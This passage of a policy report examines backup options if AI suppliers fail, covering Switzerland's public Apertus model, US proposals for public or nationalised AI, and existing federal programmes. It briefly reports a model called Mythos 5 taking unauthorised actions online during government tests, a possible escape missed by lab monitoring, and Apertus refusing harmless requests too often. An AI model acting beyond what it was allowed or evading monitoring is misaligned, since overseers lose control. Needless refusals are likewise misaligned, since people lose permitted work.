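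The labs may also reject the bargain. According to the institute, they keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. The bargain would help them fight distillation together but require them to publish models that rivals could copy outright. A lab that valued its secrets more than legal permission to cooperate would refuse, and nobody would get its weights. Congress could make labs more likely to accept by asking for older or smaller models, but then more developers would keep using Chinese ones.

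### Schneier's case for defence over control

Bruce Schneier argues that attempts to control these models are now futile and that policy should turn to defence. The Berkman Klein Center's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* summarises his *Foreign Policy* essay on the Hugging Face intrusion. He thinks any regulation, including rules about who may use frontier models defensively, would have to be global, which he considers close to impossible. He expects the companies' money to make even national rules in the US ineffective.

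A rule that binds Anthropic and OpenAI delays an attacker by months if a Chinese company publishes a similar open-weight model. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. A defender can't prevent this by restricting GLM-5.3, because people already have it, but getting updates to users faster would help.

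Control may still be worthwhile for future models. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards. So a control that holds for only six months has some value if defenders use the time. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can work even after a developer has published the weights, if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Specialised chips are one candidate, since a model the size of GLM-5.2 needs hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory. But the same controls could stop a hospital abroad from buying a server to run its own backstop.

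Restraint outside the United States is also more plausible than Schneier suggests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The delay was short, and users can remove any refusals Z.ai added. China's draft export rules could have a larger effect, although Beijing may want them more for bargaining power than for safety.

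People also disagree about whether open models would help defenders as much as attackers. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argues that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated and says that developers should not release dangerous capabilities openly. He points out that a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Few hospitals have Hugging Face's chips and engineers, so its success is weak evidence that they could defend themselves the same way. If policy turns to defence, hospitals will need someone to run the model for them and install the repairs it recommends.

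## Apertus, Switzerland's public model

Hospitals that can't run a large model themselves could use one that a public body runs. Switzerland already has a public model, Apertus, and a year's experience with it.

### Who builds it and what they publish

Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, develop Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. According to USI's *Apertus* (2025), the Swiss Confederation funds and supports the work. The model comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and its licence allows commercial use.

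Apertus easily meets the definition of a fully open model. According to *Apertus*, the technical report on the first version (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the team released the weights, the training code, copies of the model saved partway through training, and scripts that rebuild the training data. A published charter sets out the principles the model should follow in its answers.

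The team also left out of its training data any websites whose owners had told AI crawlers to stay away. It applied the opt-outs in place as of January 2025 to pages collected by earlier crawls too. To keep the model from memorizing passages, the team used a training method called the Goldfish objective, which skips some words when scoring the model's predictions.

This openness is useful in a long-term reserve because, if the Swiss stopped work, another group could continue from any saved copy with the same data and code. Outsiders have GLM-5.2's finished weights but not the materials to repeat its training.

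### What training took

The team trained the larger model on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it non-English. It used Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, with up to 4,096 Nvidia chips running at once. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the main run took around 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and downtime.

At full scale, each chip processed 723 tokens a second. At that rate, 4,096 chips would process 15 trillion tokens in about 59 days. The team thinks 90 days is realistic once the system is set up, because machines fail and runs have to restart. It estimates that those 90 days would use 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, assuming 560 watts per chip.

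CSCS supported the work with a grant of computing time, so the cost in money is hard to state. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 6 million chip-hours would cost $12 million, excluding salaries, experiments and failed runs.

The whole training run used 6.74 × 10²⁴ computing operations, about a fifteenth of the 10²⁶ at which China's draft export controls would begin. That is modest for a large model. But a government that began such a run on the day it lost its supplier would wait at least three months, far too long in an emergency, even if it already had the chips, the data and a trained team.

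### Versions 1.5 and 2.0

The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus 1.5* that the team continued training the existing models, with 4 trillion more tokens for the small one and 2 trillion for the large one. Apertus can now take in images and audio, handle documents four times as long as before, and reason step by step before it answers.

Blick reports that Apertus 2.0 is in training on thousands of chips in Lugano and that its release is planned for 2027. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, says it will be the largest model the team can train on its own infrastructure. The team is concentrating on programming, mathematics and multi-step tasks. Schlag says Switzerland develops its own AI because access to foreign models isn't guaranteed. Blick gives the June suspension of Anthropic's models as an example.

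### How good it is

Xu and colleagues tested Apertus 1.5 against other models that anyone can download. These are some of their scores, in per cent, with step-by-step reasoning switched off for every model:

| Test | Apertus 1.0 (70B) | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | OLMo 3.1 (32B, fully open) | Qwen3.5 (27B, open-weight) | Gemma 4 (31B, open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 44.7 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
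| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 90.9 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 89.6 | 96.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 61.8 | 72.1 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.3 | 77.8 |

Apertus 1.5 is clearly better than its predecessor and now follows instructions about as well as the other models. In most other respects it is well behind Qwen and Gemma, which have less than half as many parameters, and Gemma is better even on knowledge of Switzerland. Apertus scored 32% in science, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on a test with four options per question.

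People who work with Apertus often blame the gap on its strict rules about data. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim (2026), in *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, that truly open-source developers can't use some data and that performance suffers as a result. The data rules are probably part of the reason, but OLMo, from the American institute AI2, also publishes its training data. On the 2025 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, OLMo scored 79% with reasoning switched on and Apertus scored 22%. A fully open model can therefore do well at mathematics, although the Swiss rules on opt-outs may lower performance further. If the training method is the larger cause, version 2.0 could close some of the gap.

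Few evaluations compare Apertus directly with closed models. The Zurich digital agency Liip put 20 questions to two versions of Apertus and two OpenAI models. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* reports that 75% of the new version's answers were good, compared with 90% for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and 95% for the recent GPT-5.6 Luna. The gap to GPT-4o-mini is three answers.

Liip cares most about faithfulness, meaning how fully the available sources support an answer. Apertus 1.5 scored 0.61, almost the same as the first version, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.85. Josef Kruckenberg of Liip told Ibrahim that the agency had not yet used Apertus in client projects. He doesn't blame the model for every error. When Liip's system gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population, the search software was partly at fault because it had picked an outdated source.

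Some early users called the first version "unusable". Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company in Ticino that builds products on Apertus, estimates that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models at release. His company has an interest in praising Apertus, so his estimate deserves some weight. By comparison, AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind at hacking.

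In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), Schlag says the project aims to provide trustworthy, transparent AI that organisations can build on, not to compete with private companies' frontier models. That is a reasonable aim for a research project, but in an emergency, users would compare Apertus with the system they had just lost.

### Ticino's translation service

The best-documented use is in the canton of Ticino, whose staff handle confidential papers in Italian, German, French, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages. They may use online translators such as DeepL, but must first remove personal details by hand where the rules require it. The cantonal computer centre has therefore installed an Apertus-based translation tool on hardware in its own building.

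EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026) describes how Artificialy adapted the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model with increasingly selective sets of translations, and finally with human feedback. The model's score on the company's own test rose from 90% to 94%, compared with 91.4% for Meta's much larger Llama Scout without such training. The canton planned to try the tool first with about 100 employees who translate every day.

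Artificialy sells the tool, so its test is weak evidence, but Xu and colleagues found something similar. The small Apertus 1.5 translated Swiss government texts in 12 language combinations and was never more than 0.6 points behind Gemma 4 on an automatic measure of translation quality. A cheap public model can therefore nearly match a much larger open-weight one at translation.

Ticino set the system up for privacy, but it also has most of what a backstop needs. If every hosted translator went offline, the migration office could keep translating. The office had already replaced one model in the tool, Mixtral from the French company Mistral, so its technicians and supplier know how to switch models.

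Other uses are harder to count, because one download may lead to no use or to a service for thousands of people. Users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, Ibrahim reports, and the project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The Basel news site Bajour uses a local copy to prepare political news and search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. The Federal Supreme Court is running a pilot, according to ti&m.

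### Which essential tasks it could take over

Apertus could take over official translation immediately, at least where it is already installed. It could probably also summarise letters, sort them by subject and draft routine replies for staff to check. Much of a town hall's daily work is like this, and most of it doesn't need a frontier model.

A benefits office would have to be more careful. Apertus could translate a claim and summarise it for a case worker, but with a faithfulness score of 0.61 it shouldn't explain to claimants what they are entitled to. Version 1.5 declines more often when it lacks information, which is safer than giving a wrong answer but leaves staff with more work. Apertus also shouldn't route emergency calls by voice yet. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) calls its speech processing experimental.

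Companies that rely on AI agents to maintain software would find Apertus a poor replacement. Its programming scores are low. Its download page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, also says that the model can't use tools while its reasoning mode is on, so an agent has to do without one or the other.

Refusals would be another problem for a forensic team like Hugging Face's. Xu and colleagues found that the final stages of training made Apertus much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and an attack log is full of such material. A public developer has good reasons to be this cautious. But the Apertus team also publishes copies of the model from before those stages, and a forensic team could run one that might refuse less, though it would still be weak at programming.

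Apertus is at least easy to install. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of the large model take up 140 GB and those of the small one 16 GB, compared with 1,488 GB for GLM-5.2. The example on the download page splits the large model over four chips, which a hospital could fit into half a server. But Gemma and Qwen need even less memory and do better on most of these tests, so an organisation that only wants a capable spare model would be better off with one of those. Apertus makes sense for an organisation that also wants to know what went into the model and to have a supplier outside the United States and China for future versions.

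### Why published weights are not yet a service

Ticino needed chips, a data centre, technicians and a specialist company before it could use a free model. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in "Position: If open source is to win, it must go public" that this is the general problem with open AI. Traditional open-source software runs on an ordinary computer, so publishing it was almost enough to give people access. A large model's weights are unusable without a continuing supply of computing power. Hosted services also come with search tools, regular updates and uptime guarantees.

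Tan and colleagues compare the result to a library so large that readers need to hire a guide to find a book. The books are free, but in practice only people who can pay for a guide can read them. The paper calls for public money to cover running and maintaining models as well as training them, and for publicly accountable institutions to host them.

Their main example is the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that pools donated computing power from several countries and offers free access to public models. It is the official international provider of Apertus. Anyone can chat with the small model on its website without an account, and the utility also runs a platform for developers. Tan belongs to the Public AI Network and gives a contact address at the utility's domain, so he has an interest in its success.

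The paper's description of the utility and the announcement of Apertus 1.5 both omit how many chips the utility can use, how many requests those chips can handle, and how often the service has been down. Without those figures, nobody should rely on it in an emergency plan. Donations from several countries protect it against a single government's order, but donors may want their chips back in an emergency that affects them too.

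If a million people turned to Apertus after another cutoff, and one in a hundred had a request running at any moment, the service would have to handle 10,000 requests at once. At 16 requests per chip, a generous figure for long documents, that would take about 625 chips. Alps has 10,752, so Switzerland could in principle serve those people with about 6% of the machine, perhaps by slowing the training of version 2.0.

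Getting an agreement to hand over the chips at short notice would be harder. Alps is a research supercomputer with other users. When the Apertus team was collecting images from the web, its repeated attempts to reach blocked sites risked getting the machine's shared internet address banned, which would have disrupted unrelated scientific work. An emergency service open to the public would cause many more such conflicts.

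One objection to public funding is that companies already host open models, often cheaply. More than ten providers offer Apertus, including Swisscom, Infomaniak and Proton. Tan and colleagues reply that a company can change its terms or stop at any time, and mention that Alibaba ended free access to its Qwen Code tool in April 2026. This reply is less convincing for Apertus than for a model with one host, because all the providers are unlikely to stop at once. But they might not have spare chips when everyone wanted some, and they would probably serve their own paying customers first. Public money would do more for emergencies if it bought reserved capacity, from those companies or from CSCS, than if it paid for another free chatbot.

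### How independent is it?

Suppose the United States banned American supplies to Switzerland, a much broader measure than the order of June 2026. The last column is a judgement about what would happen to Apertus:

| Layer | What Apertus relies on | After an American ban |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Installed chips keep working, but replacements stop |
| Data centre | CSCS, with a machine from the American company HPE | Keeps running without the maker's support |
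| Power | Swiss hydropower | No change |
| Software | Open-source code, much of it from Nvidia, and Nvidia's drivers | Existing copies work, but fixes may stop |
| Distribution | Hugging Face and GitHub | New downloads may stop |
| Staff | Swiss universities and CSCS | Little change |
| Budget | Swiss public funds | No change |

Apertus would keep running through such a ban, which a hosted American model might not. But Apertus would gradually get worse, because chips wear out and the team could no longer buy better ones for its next model.

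The software would probably cause trouble sooner. During the first training run, a fault in an Nvidia driver made performance unpredictable, and the engineers could only get round it by switching off a feature. In another case, the machine didn't clear its memory properly, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues concluded that only a driver update could fully fix the problem. Swiss engineers can work around such problems for a while, but they can't rewrite Nvidia's drivers.

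Some of the training material came from abroad too. The team used Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS to turn written questions into speech, and other developers' models to caption some images. Apertus may therefore share some mistakes with the models it would replace, even though the Swiss ran the training.

The distribution layer changed most in 2026. The team keeps the weights on Hugging Face, where users must log in and accept its conditions before downloading them. In September, The Next Web reported that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave it open. Nvidia has good commercial reasons to keep that promise, since free models help it sell chips. But the purchase would make Nvidia both the supplier of Apertus's chips and the owner of the main source of its weights. A legal order or a serious break-in at Nvidia could then affect both the chip supply and access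 to the weights.

This dependence is easy to remove. The Apertus licence lets anyone keep and share copies, so CSCS or a national library could offer the weights from its own servers. It could host the software too. At release, version 1.5 needed a modified version of vLLM, which the team distributed through GitHub, a Microsoft company.

The Apertus download page strongly advises users to fetch new weights every six months, because the team uses new versions to handle requests to delete personal data. A hospital that kept an old copy for emergencies would have to decide whether it was still comfortable using it.

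Apertus's staff and budget are both Swiss, but not necessarily secure. The first technical report names a core team of 17. Only six of them are in the core team of 23 for version 1.5, although two others stayed on as contributors and the same three researchers still lead the project. Such turnover is normal at universities, but it would be a weakness in an emergency service, which needs people on call who know the system well.

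The budget depends on continued goodwill. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and Lavrovsky admits that people disagree about this. Researchers in other fields want the same chips, and a backstop that did nothing visible between emergencies would be even harder to defend against their claims.

A ban on American supplies is only one possible cause of disruption. A fire at Lugano would stop the training of version 2.0, but Ticino's translators could keep working because they have their own chips in their own building. They could also keep working if Hugging Face went offline or the Public AI Inference Utility ran out of donors. Apertus is about as independent as a system on Nvidia chips can be for users who have installed it in advance, but users who planned to find it online in an emergency would depend on several of the companies that a backstop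 is supposed to replace.

### Other state programmes

Many governments want something similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted 184 state-backed sovereign AI projects in 67 countries and the European Union by mid-2026, 41 of them new that year. *AI自主抗衡大國／多國布局主權AI 防美中牽制* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet udn, gives these figures and several examples. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are spending mainly on data centres, India and Singapore have developed models for their own languages, and Britain has set up a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies.

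A backstop is part of the motive for these programmes. Courtney Lang, a cybersecurity expert at a technology industry association, said that countries are developing domestic AI and alternative suppliers so that they have other options if a service is interrupted. But the CNAS figure counts programmes regardless of what they produce. A start-up fund and a data centre that hosts rented American models both count, though neither would necessarily keep a hospital's software running during an interruption.

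Some programmes may increase the dependence they are meant to reduce. Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, reports on a July 2026 study from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The study argues that the sovereign AI packages sold by Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI give countries more control over where their systems are and whose law applies, but not over the underlying technology. A buyer could keep its data at home and still lose access to the model. Ticino controls both its data and the model because it holds its own copy of the weights.

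The market research firm Counterpoint found that developers had trained 92% of sovereign language models on Nvidia chips. CNAS concludes that most countries can manage such dependence but not end it, by controlling the most important parts and relying on partners for the rest. For a backstop, the most important parts would be a tested copy of the weights and enough installed chips to run it.

Separate national models also split the available money and computing power. Tan and colleagues blame this for the weakness of earlier European projects, none of which had enough chips to build a frontier model. European institutions have since begun to pool their computing time.

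Countries can also save effort by adapting an existing model. AI Singapore built a version of its SEA-LION model on Apertus, partly because it could see exactly what data the Swiss had used. An African government could do the same without 4,096 chips of its own, and the first version of Apertus already covered many African languages. The adapted model would inherit Apertus's faults as well as its abilities, and the government would still need servers and people to run it. But adapting the small Apertus model would take far less time than the five to ten years Abdillahi expects shared African infrastructure to take.

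## American proposals for a publicly run AI system

Switzerland trains its own model partly because it can't count on access to foreign ones. The leading labs are in the United States, but American supporters of public AI fear that their government depends on too few of them.

In 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, published *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a detailed version of this argument by Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official. They begin by claiming that AI matters to national security because it could decide the rivalry with China, armies already use it in war, and some of the people who build it warn of catastrophe. They then say that very few companies supply it, counting one maker of the specialised chips, three big cloud companies and a handful of labs. These companies have to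 make money for their shareholders, which may lead them to act against the national interest, for example to protect their business in China. A government with no other source of AI therefore gives these companies power over its decisions.

Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the government can't just buy AI from more companies, because dominant technology companies tend to stifle new rivals and more suppliers won't appear without help. They want a public system and tighter regulation of the private ones.

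### What the government would own and regulate

Sitaraman and Pascal divide AI into layers: hardware, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. They want the government to build data centres, run its own cloud, prepare public data for training and develop models. They don't propose a state chip factory, so the system would still need chips from private companies, as Apertus does. They also want the government to hire many more technical staff, because agencies that contract everything out lose the ability to judge what they are buying.

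In *Build AI by the People, for the People*, Schneier argues that the government could develop a public model and leave chips and data centres to private companies. This would cost less than owning the hardware too, but the model would depend on a commercial host.

Sitaraman and Pascal accept that the public system might serve only the government. It could then support a benefits office during an emergency, but not a private hospital or a company like Hugging Face.

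Sitaraman and Pascal draw their proposed regulations from the history of railways and public utilities. Under structural separation, a company that provides essential infrastructure can't also sell services that depend on it. American law once stopped railways from owning the companies whose coal they carried, and Sitaraman and Pascal would similarly separate chip makers, cloud companies and model developers. They would also restrict foreign ownership and impose non-discrimination rules, which would require each of these companies to serve all customers on equal terms.

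These rules would do little in an emergency. A cloud company that owned no lab would have no model of its own to favour when customers needed a replacement, but two labs could still rent machines in the same building. Equal terms wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because a filter that blocks attack code for every customer already applies equally. Strict equality might also prevent labs from giving vetted defenders special access, unless the rules made an exception for security work.

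### The argument from resilience

Sitaraman and Pascal's paper makes several arguments for public AI, which would require different systems. The competition argument is that companies will charge less and innovate more if the government can do the work itself. This could hold even if the government rarely used its system. The democracy argument is that Congress, the courts and the press can oversee a public system and protect people's rights. This requires public control, but not a backup system. Sitaraman and Pascal also want public models for safety research, which they think private companies neglect.

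Only the resilience argument is about what happens when a supplier fails. It relies on three cases: an accident (the faulty CrowdStrike update), an attack (the hack of Microsoft's government customers), and an owner's decision (Elon Musk's refusal to provide Starlink satellite service for a Ukrainian operation). Sitaraman and Pascal also expect that if someone uses AI to attack the United States, the government will need even better AI to repair the damage. Hugging Face had a similar need in July 2026.

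The proposals don't explain how an agency would switch to the public system or how much capacity the system would keep free. This is a serious gap because the goals of resilience and competition conflict. To compete on price, a public cloud should keep its machines busy, but a backstop needs machines that can drop their current work at short notice.

The CrowdStrike case is also weak evidence for public ownership. Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, points out that the airlines that didn't use CrowdStrike escaped the failure. Variety in software protected the industry, and a public AI system would add useful variety only if it didn't share the weakness that made the private ones fail.

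### Lockwood's objections in 2026

Glenn Lockwood, who worked on government supercomputers before moving to the AI infrastructure business, wrote an almost line-by-line critique of the Vanderbilt paper. He has an interest in the private side of the argument and says he is an expert in neither AI nor policy, but he knows the problems of running large public machines from experience.

His main objection is that the government would have to pay AI experts more than it pays the president to compete with industry, and that many would still leave because government work is slow and bureaucratic. The pay gap is probably worse now. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders sold more than 23 million shares at $83 each when the company went public in November, which comes to about $1.9 billion. But a backstop doesn't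 necessarily need such sought-after experts. The core team for the first Apertus had 17 members, and installing and testing a finished model takes fewer rare skills than training one.

Lockwood also thinks duplicating the labs' infrastructure would cost too much. This objection still holds for any plan to match the frontier. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone has committed about $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure. The objection doesn't apply to a modest public model, since the main training run for Apertus used about $12 million of computing time at an assumed rental price.

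He writes that six months is a very short time for a government but a very long time in the AI industry. A public body that trained its own model would probably fall behind, as the Swiss did. One that installed each good open-weight model as it came out could stay within several months of the frontier if it could approve new models quickly. A year-long procurement process would undo much of the benefit.

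Lockwood calls the government's existing supercomputers "completely unresilient". He would like a government laboratory with one of the world's ten fastest machines to fully train a trillion-parameter model, rather than run a few steps and write a paper about it. Switzerland's national centre has since trained a complete model, but a much smaller one, with 70 billion parameters. For a backstop, a public centre's ability to answer requests day and night matters more than its ability to train a model, and it requires different skills.

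He also asks what would happen to a public system when Congress fails to pass a budget, which is still a relevant question. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that the Department of Energy was running on temporary funding due to expire at midnight on 11 December 2026. Congress could protect a backstop by funding it several years in advance. Otherwise, a political dispute could shut it down during an emergency.

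Events have weakened some of Lockwood's other objections. When Sitaraman and Pascal warned that a contractor might withhold products over a political disagreement, he asked when a major technology company had ever done so. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is now an example, although the company restricted some uses rather than cutting the Pentagon off.

Lockwood also rejected the idea that a classified government facility would contain a dangerous model better than a lab would, arguing that labs already guard their training sites at least as well. The intrusion at Hugging Face showed that the labs' containment is worse than he suggested. But a government might not do better, since Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online during the British government's tests.

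He proposes that the government partner with companies instead. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, have long relied on contractors to build and run their supercomputers. He thinks this shows that the government can support science without owning every layer of the technology. The federal government has mostly taken this approach since, which makes public computing cheaper and quicker to build but leaves it dependent on the companies it might have to replace.

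### Taking over OpenAI and Anthropic

A government could also avoid the staffing problem by taking over a lab that already has the staff. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose doing this if investors conclude that the two companies will never make enough money. They argue that investors may do so because models are expensive to train and go out of date within months, the best ones perform much alike, and Chinese competitors give away models that are only slightly worse.

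Schneier and Sanders would split each AI company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory supervised by Congress. The computing side would become a regulated utility with local or regional owners, like a water or electricity company. Executives and investors would get no generous payout. Researchers would earn civil-service pay, and Schneier and Sanders are willing to lose anyone who finds that too little.

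Investors haven't rejected Anthropic so far. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion in November, and its shares ended the first day 17% above the offer price. Investors could still change their minds. WGCU reports that the Nasdaq had fallen by more than 11% since early October amid worries about an AI bubble.

The plan would work best as a backstop against bankruptcy. If a lab ran out of money, its customers could lose a model that was working well. A government that stepped in quickly could keep the servers on, so customers would avoid the move to an unfamiliar system that an open-weight model would require.

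Taking over a lab would work much less well after a safeguard failure. The new public agency would start with the same models, filters, monitors and test environments. If OpenAI's monitoring had missed an escape before a takeover, it could miss the next one afterward. Taking over the lab would keep the people who understand the failed system, which would help with repairs, but customers would still need another system to use in the meantime.

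In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls for nationalisation on grounds closer to safety. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says it can't be left to oligarchs. On those grounds, the government could take over the companies before any financial collapse, but changing the owner would still not provide a second model.

A takeover might also be extremely expensive. About $70 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments fall due within 12 months, according to Anews. That is more than a third of the entire federal research and development portfolio, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion. Bankruptcy might let the government renegotiate or drop some of these contracts, but running the models requires many of the machines they pay for.

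Civil-service pay could also lead the most sought-after researchers to leave for a private or foreign lab. A lab's staff are the main reason to take it over. If those researchers left, the government would keep the model weights, which would go out of date, but lose many of the people who could develop new ones.

Nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic would make them less independent of each other. A customer who loses OpenAI's models today can switch to Anthropic's. If Congress funded both companies, one budget dispute could stop both. Schneier and Sanders also want less duplication in training, because it wastes money and energy. Their complaint is fair, but some of this duplication gives customers an alternative.

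### Thierer's case against government control

Adam Thierer opposes all such plans in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation, and he calls shareholdings and profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalisation. In his view, both rest on the mistaken belief that AI is too important to leave to competition.

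Thierer sees markets as a way to find out which ideas work. Companies try different things, most of them fail, and customers learn from the result. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He expects stagnation and sees a threat to free speech. To address concerns about AI, he prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

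This is a good argument against putting OpenAI and Anthropic under one owner, since a backstop also depends on people having tried different approaches. It is much weaker against a small public system that runs alongside the private ones, because that would add a competitor without requiring officials to control anyone else's research. Officials would have to choose which model to keep in reserve, but hospitals and banks make the same kind of choice.

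Thierer's remedies don't ensure that essential services can continue if they lose their AI model. A tax, for example, wouldn't keep a benefits office running. A general rule requiring these services to have a tested replacement might, and it would fit his preference for rules over ownership.

### Why a shareholding creates no second system

President Trump has shown more interest in the government owning shares in AI companies than in public laboratories. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that in June he raised the possibility of taking stakes in companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. One proposal would have OpenAI donate shares to a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company.

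CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* relays reports that OpenAI discussed giving the government a 5% stake, while Anthropic had held no such talks as of July. Trump's model for such stakes is the 2025 deal with the chip maker Intel, in which the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the company and got no board seat.

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's profits and usually to a vote, but it doesn't create another set of model weights or another data centre. If the government had owned 5% of Anthropic in June 2026, Fable 5 would still have gone offline.

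Owning half of a lab might let the government order it to give a copy of its model to a separate operator. The copy could be useful because it would survive a fire or bankruptcy at the lab. But the government could get the copy through a contract or a law without buying shares, and the copy would still have the original's flaws.

Owning shares could also make officials slower to act on a safeguard failure. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which would make a 5% stake worth $70 billion. If suspending its best model cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $7 billion on paper. A backstop would still have to be built, though income from the shares might help pay for it.

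### The public programmes that exist

The United States already spends public money on AI computing and models. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 to give researchers access to computing power, data and models. It has served about 900 research teams and educators, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). In September 2026 the NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to make NAIRR permanent.

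The NAIRR operations award comes to $7 million a year. It covers operations and coordination but not infrastructure, according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, GrantExec's summary of the call for bids. The computing power comes from public centres and, by the NSF's count, more than 25 private partners, which include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). Sitaraman and Pascal complained in 2024 that NAIRR was not truly public because it depended on the dominant companies, which is still a fair description. If OpenAI's systems failed, NAIRR's users could lose part of their own supply of computing power.

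The Genesis Mission is much larger. President Trump created it in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, and the Department of Energy runs it. FedScoop reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion and that companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help. Some of that help would disappear if a lab had to withdraw its model.

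Accounts differ on how much of the public money is new. Lockwood writes in later notes that the mission started without extra funding and that the department relabelled existing research budgets. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* likewise traces most of the early awards to the department's regular budget. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) notes that Darío Gil, the mission's director, rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds. Gil agrees, however, that the mission needs more money.

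Congress has been cautious about providing the money. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, which the American Institute of Physics says would support three new supercomputers. A Senate draft in November included up to $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. That is close to the $455 million the White House requested in 2024 for an earlier AI programme at the same department, although the labs' spending has risen sharply since then.

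The first of the three machines, Lux, opened to scientific users at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* reports that it has more than 4,000 AMD chips in over 500 servers. AMD paid part of the cost. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* says about half of its time goes to Genesis and the rest to AMD. The other two machines, Equinox and Solstice, are joint projects with Oracle's cloud business and Nvidia, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

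The Genesis Mission supports scientific research, not the running of public services such as town halls and emergency lines. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes work at national laboratories, universities and companies on subjects such as fusion, rare-earth metals and particle physics.

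The OLMo models, from the non-profit institute AI2, are the closest American equivalent to Apertus. In August 2025 the NSF and Nvidia announced $152 million for AI2's work on open models, including $75 million from the NSF. Schneier argues that non-profit models can't substitute for a public option because donors and leaders change. This applies to AI2 too, but anyone can download the weights it has already published, and those copies would still be usable if AI2 stopped releasing models.

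California's CalCompute is still only a plan. SB 53, an AI law the state passed in September 2025, calls for a consortium to design a public computing cluster by 1 January 2027. That part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

| Programme | Public money | Computing power | Who may use it | Use in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | $35 million over five years, for coordination | Borrowed from public centres and companies | Researchers, teachers and students | Little, because it owns no machines |
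| Genesis Mission | Up to $467.8 million in the Senate's draft for 2027 | Half of Lux's 4,000 chips, with more machines planned | Funded projects and approved scientists | Possible, but it has no public service |
| OLMo | $75 million from the NSF | Mostly the user's own | Anyone | Yes, for those with hardware |
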